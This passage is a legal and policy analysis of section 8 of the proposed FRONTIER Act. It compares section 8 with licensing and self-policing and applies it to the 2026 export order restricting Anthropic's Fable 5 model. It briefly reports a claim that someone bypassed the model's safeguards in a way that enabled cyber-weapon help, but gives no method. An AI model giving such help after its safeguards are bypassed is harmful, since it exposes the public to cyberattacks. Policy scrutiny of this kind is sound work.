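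Section 8 lets a model stay on the market until the Secretary acts, whereas a licensing system would keep it off the market until officials approved it. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was considering a security review before release and compared it to FDA drug approval. Rasser proposes a mandatory 30-day review with written findings, plus a 72-hour emergency review for acute threats. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei called for mandatory outside testing two days before the Fable order.

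| | Section 8 | Rasser's review agency | Self-policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before officials act | Model can be on sale | Developer must wait for a 30-day review | Model can be on sale |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Independent agency | Developer |
| Basis for a restriction | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Independently validated security finding | Developer's own judgment |
| Time limit | 45 days, then 90 at a time | Written decision within 30 days of an emergency order | None |
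| Models used only inside a company | Covered | The routine review applies before release | Developer decides |

Government delay costs developers revenue under licensing, while under section 8 it leaves the public exposed to risk. If a new model would bring in $5 million a day, a 30-day review that began after the developer finished testing would postpone $150 million in revenue. A review that ran alongside the developer's tests might postpone none. The cost of licensing therefore depends heavily on whether the agency has enough staff to keep to its schedule.

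ARI criticizes the FRONTIER Act from the other side because the Act lets developers decide whether to release a risky model. Licensing would take that decision away from them, but a review before release would come too late for some dangers. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so its developer wouldn't yet have needed a release license. Section 8 could have applied to that model, at least in principle, because the section covers development and internal use.

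Self-policing is fast. A developer knows its model best and can withdraw it within hours without proving anything to anyone. But self-policing provides no way to resolve disagreements about whether a model is dangerous, such as the one that led to the Fable order. David Sacks said someone had bypassed the model's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon possible, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities.

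### The Fable 5 order under section 8

If section 8 had been law on June 12, the Commerce Department could not have relied on a letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the national security concern. It would have had to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity" and state what would end the order. It would also have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why it couldn't wait. Congress would have received a copy within three days. The order could also have been narrower, for example by restricting only the model's use in finding software vulnerabilities.

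It is doubtful that the evidence would have justified a final order. The Secretary would have needed to find a material risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A major cyberattack could cause that much damage, but a few minor flaws probably couldn't.

Anthropic's point that other models could find the same flaws might have helped it less than expected. The bill excludes risks from information already available in similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". GPT-5.5 is a foundation model, so Anthropic would have done better to show that public websites already described the flaws. It could also have cited a separate part of the definition, which covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available".

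The order was hard to challenge in court. The export-control statute exempts the department's decisions from the usual review of agency action, so a challenger generally has to show that an order is unconstitutional or plainly exceeds the department's authority. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a good case that this order exceeded that authority, at least for foreigners inside the United States. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to them, but someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

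No court resolved the disagreement. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Section 8 would have given Anthropic a hearing but probably no court review. If the order had been dated June 12, Anthropic could have requested a hearing until June 22, and a request made that day would have required a decision by July 22. The provisional order could have lasted until July 27. Public access to Fable 5 actually returned on June 30, after 18 days. Courts may not review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except to hear a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. If the Secretary had lifted the order on day 18, or let it expire on day 45, no court could ever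 have heard a non-constitutional challenge.

This is the most serious flaw in section 8, because a company can lose a great deal in 45 days and an administration could use a short order to punish it. Customers such as Legion would be even worse off, since only the developer can request a hearing. Congress could let a judge review a provisional order after about a week, with the order staying in force during the review. The government could still act immediately in a real emergency, but it would soon have to defend its reasons to someone outside the administration.

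Section 8 might also fail to prevent another export order. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", and the bill applies this limit to the president too. But an official could restrict a model on other grounds. The June letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia. A similar order based on espionage might fall outside the limit, even if officials' real concern was a cyberattack.

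The terms for lifting the Fable order show why this gap matters. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Anthropic agreed to work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and that the Commerce Secretary reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments. Under section 8, the Secretary would have to lift an order once the danger had passed, even if the company had promised nothing about future models.
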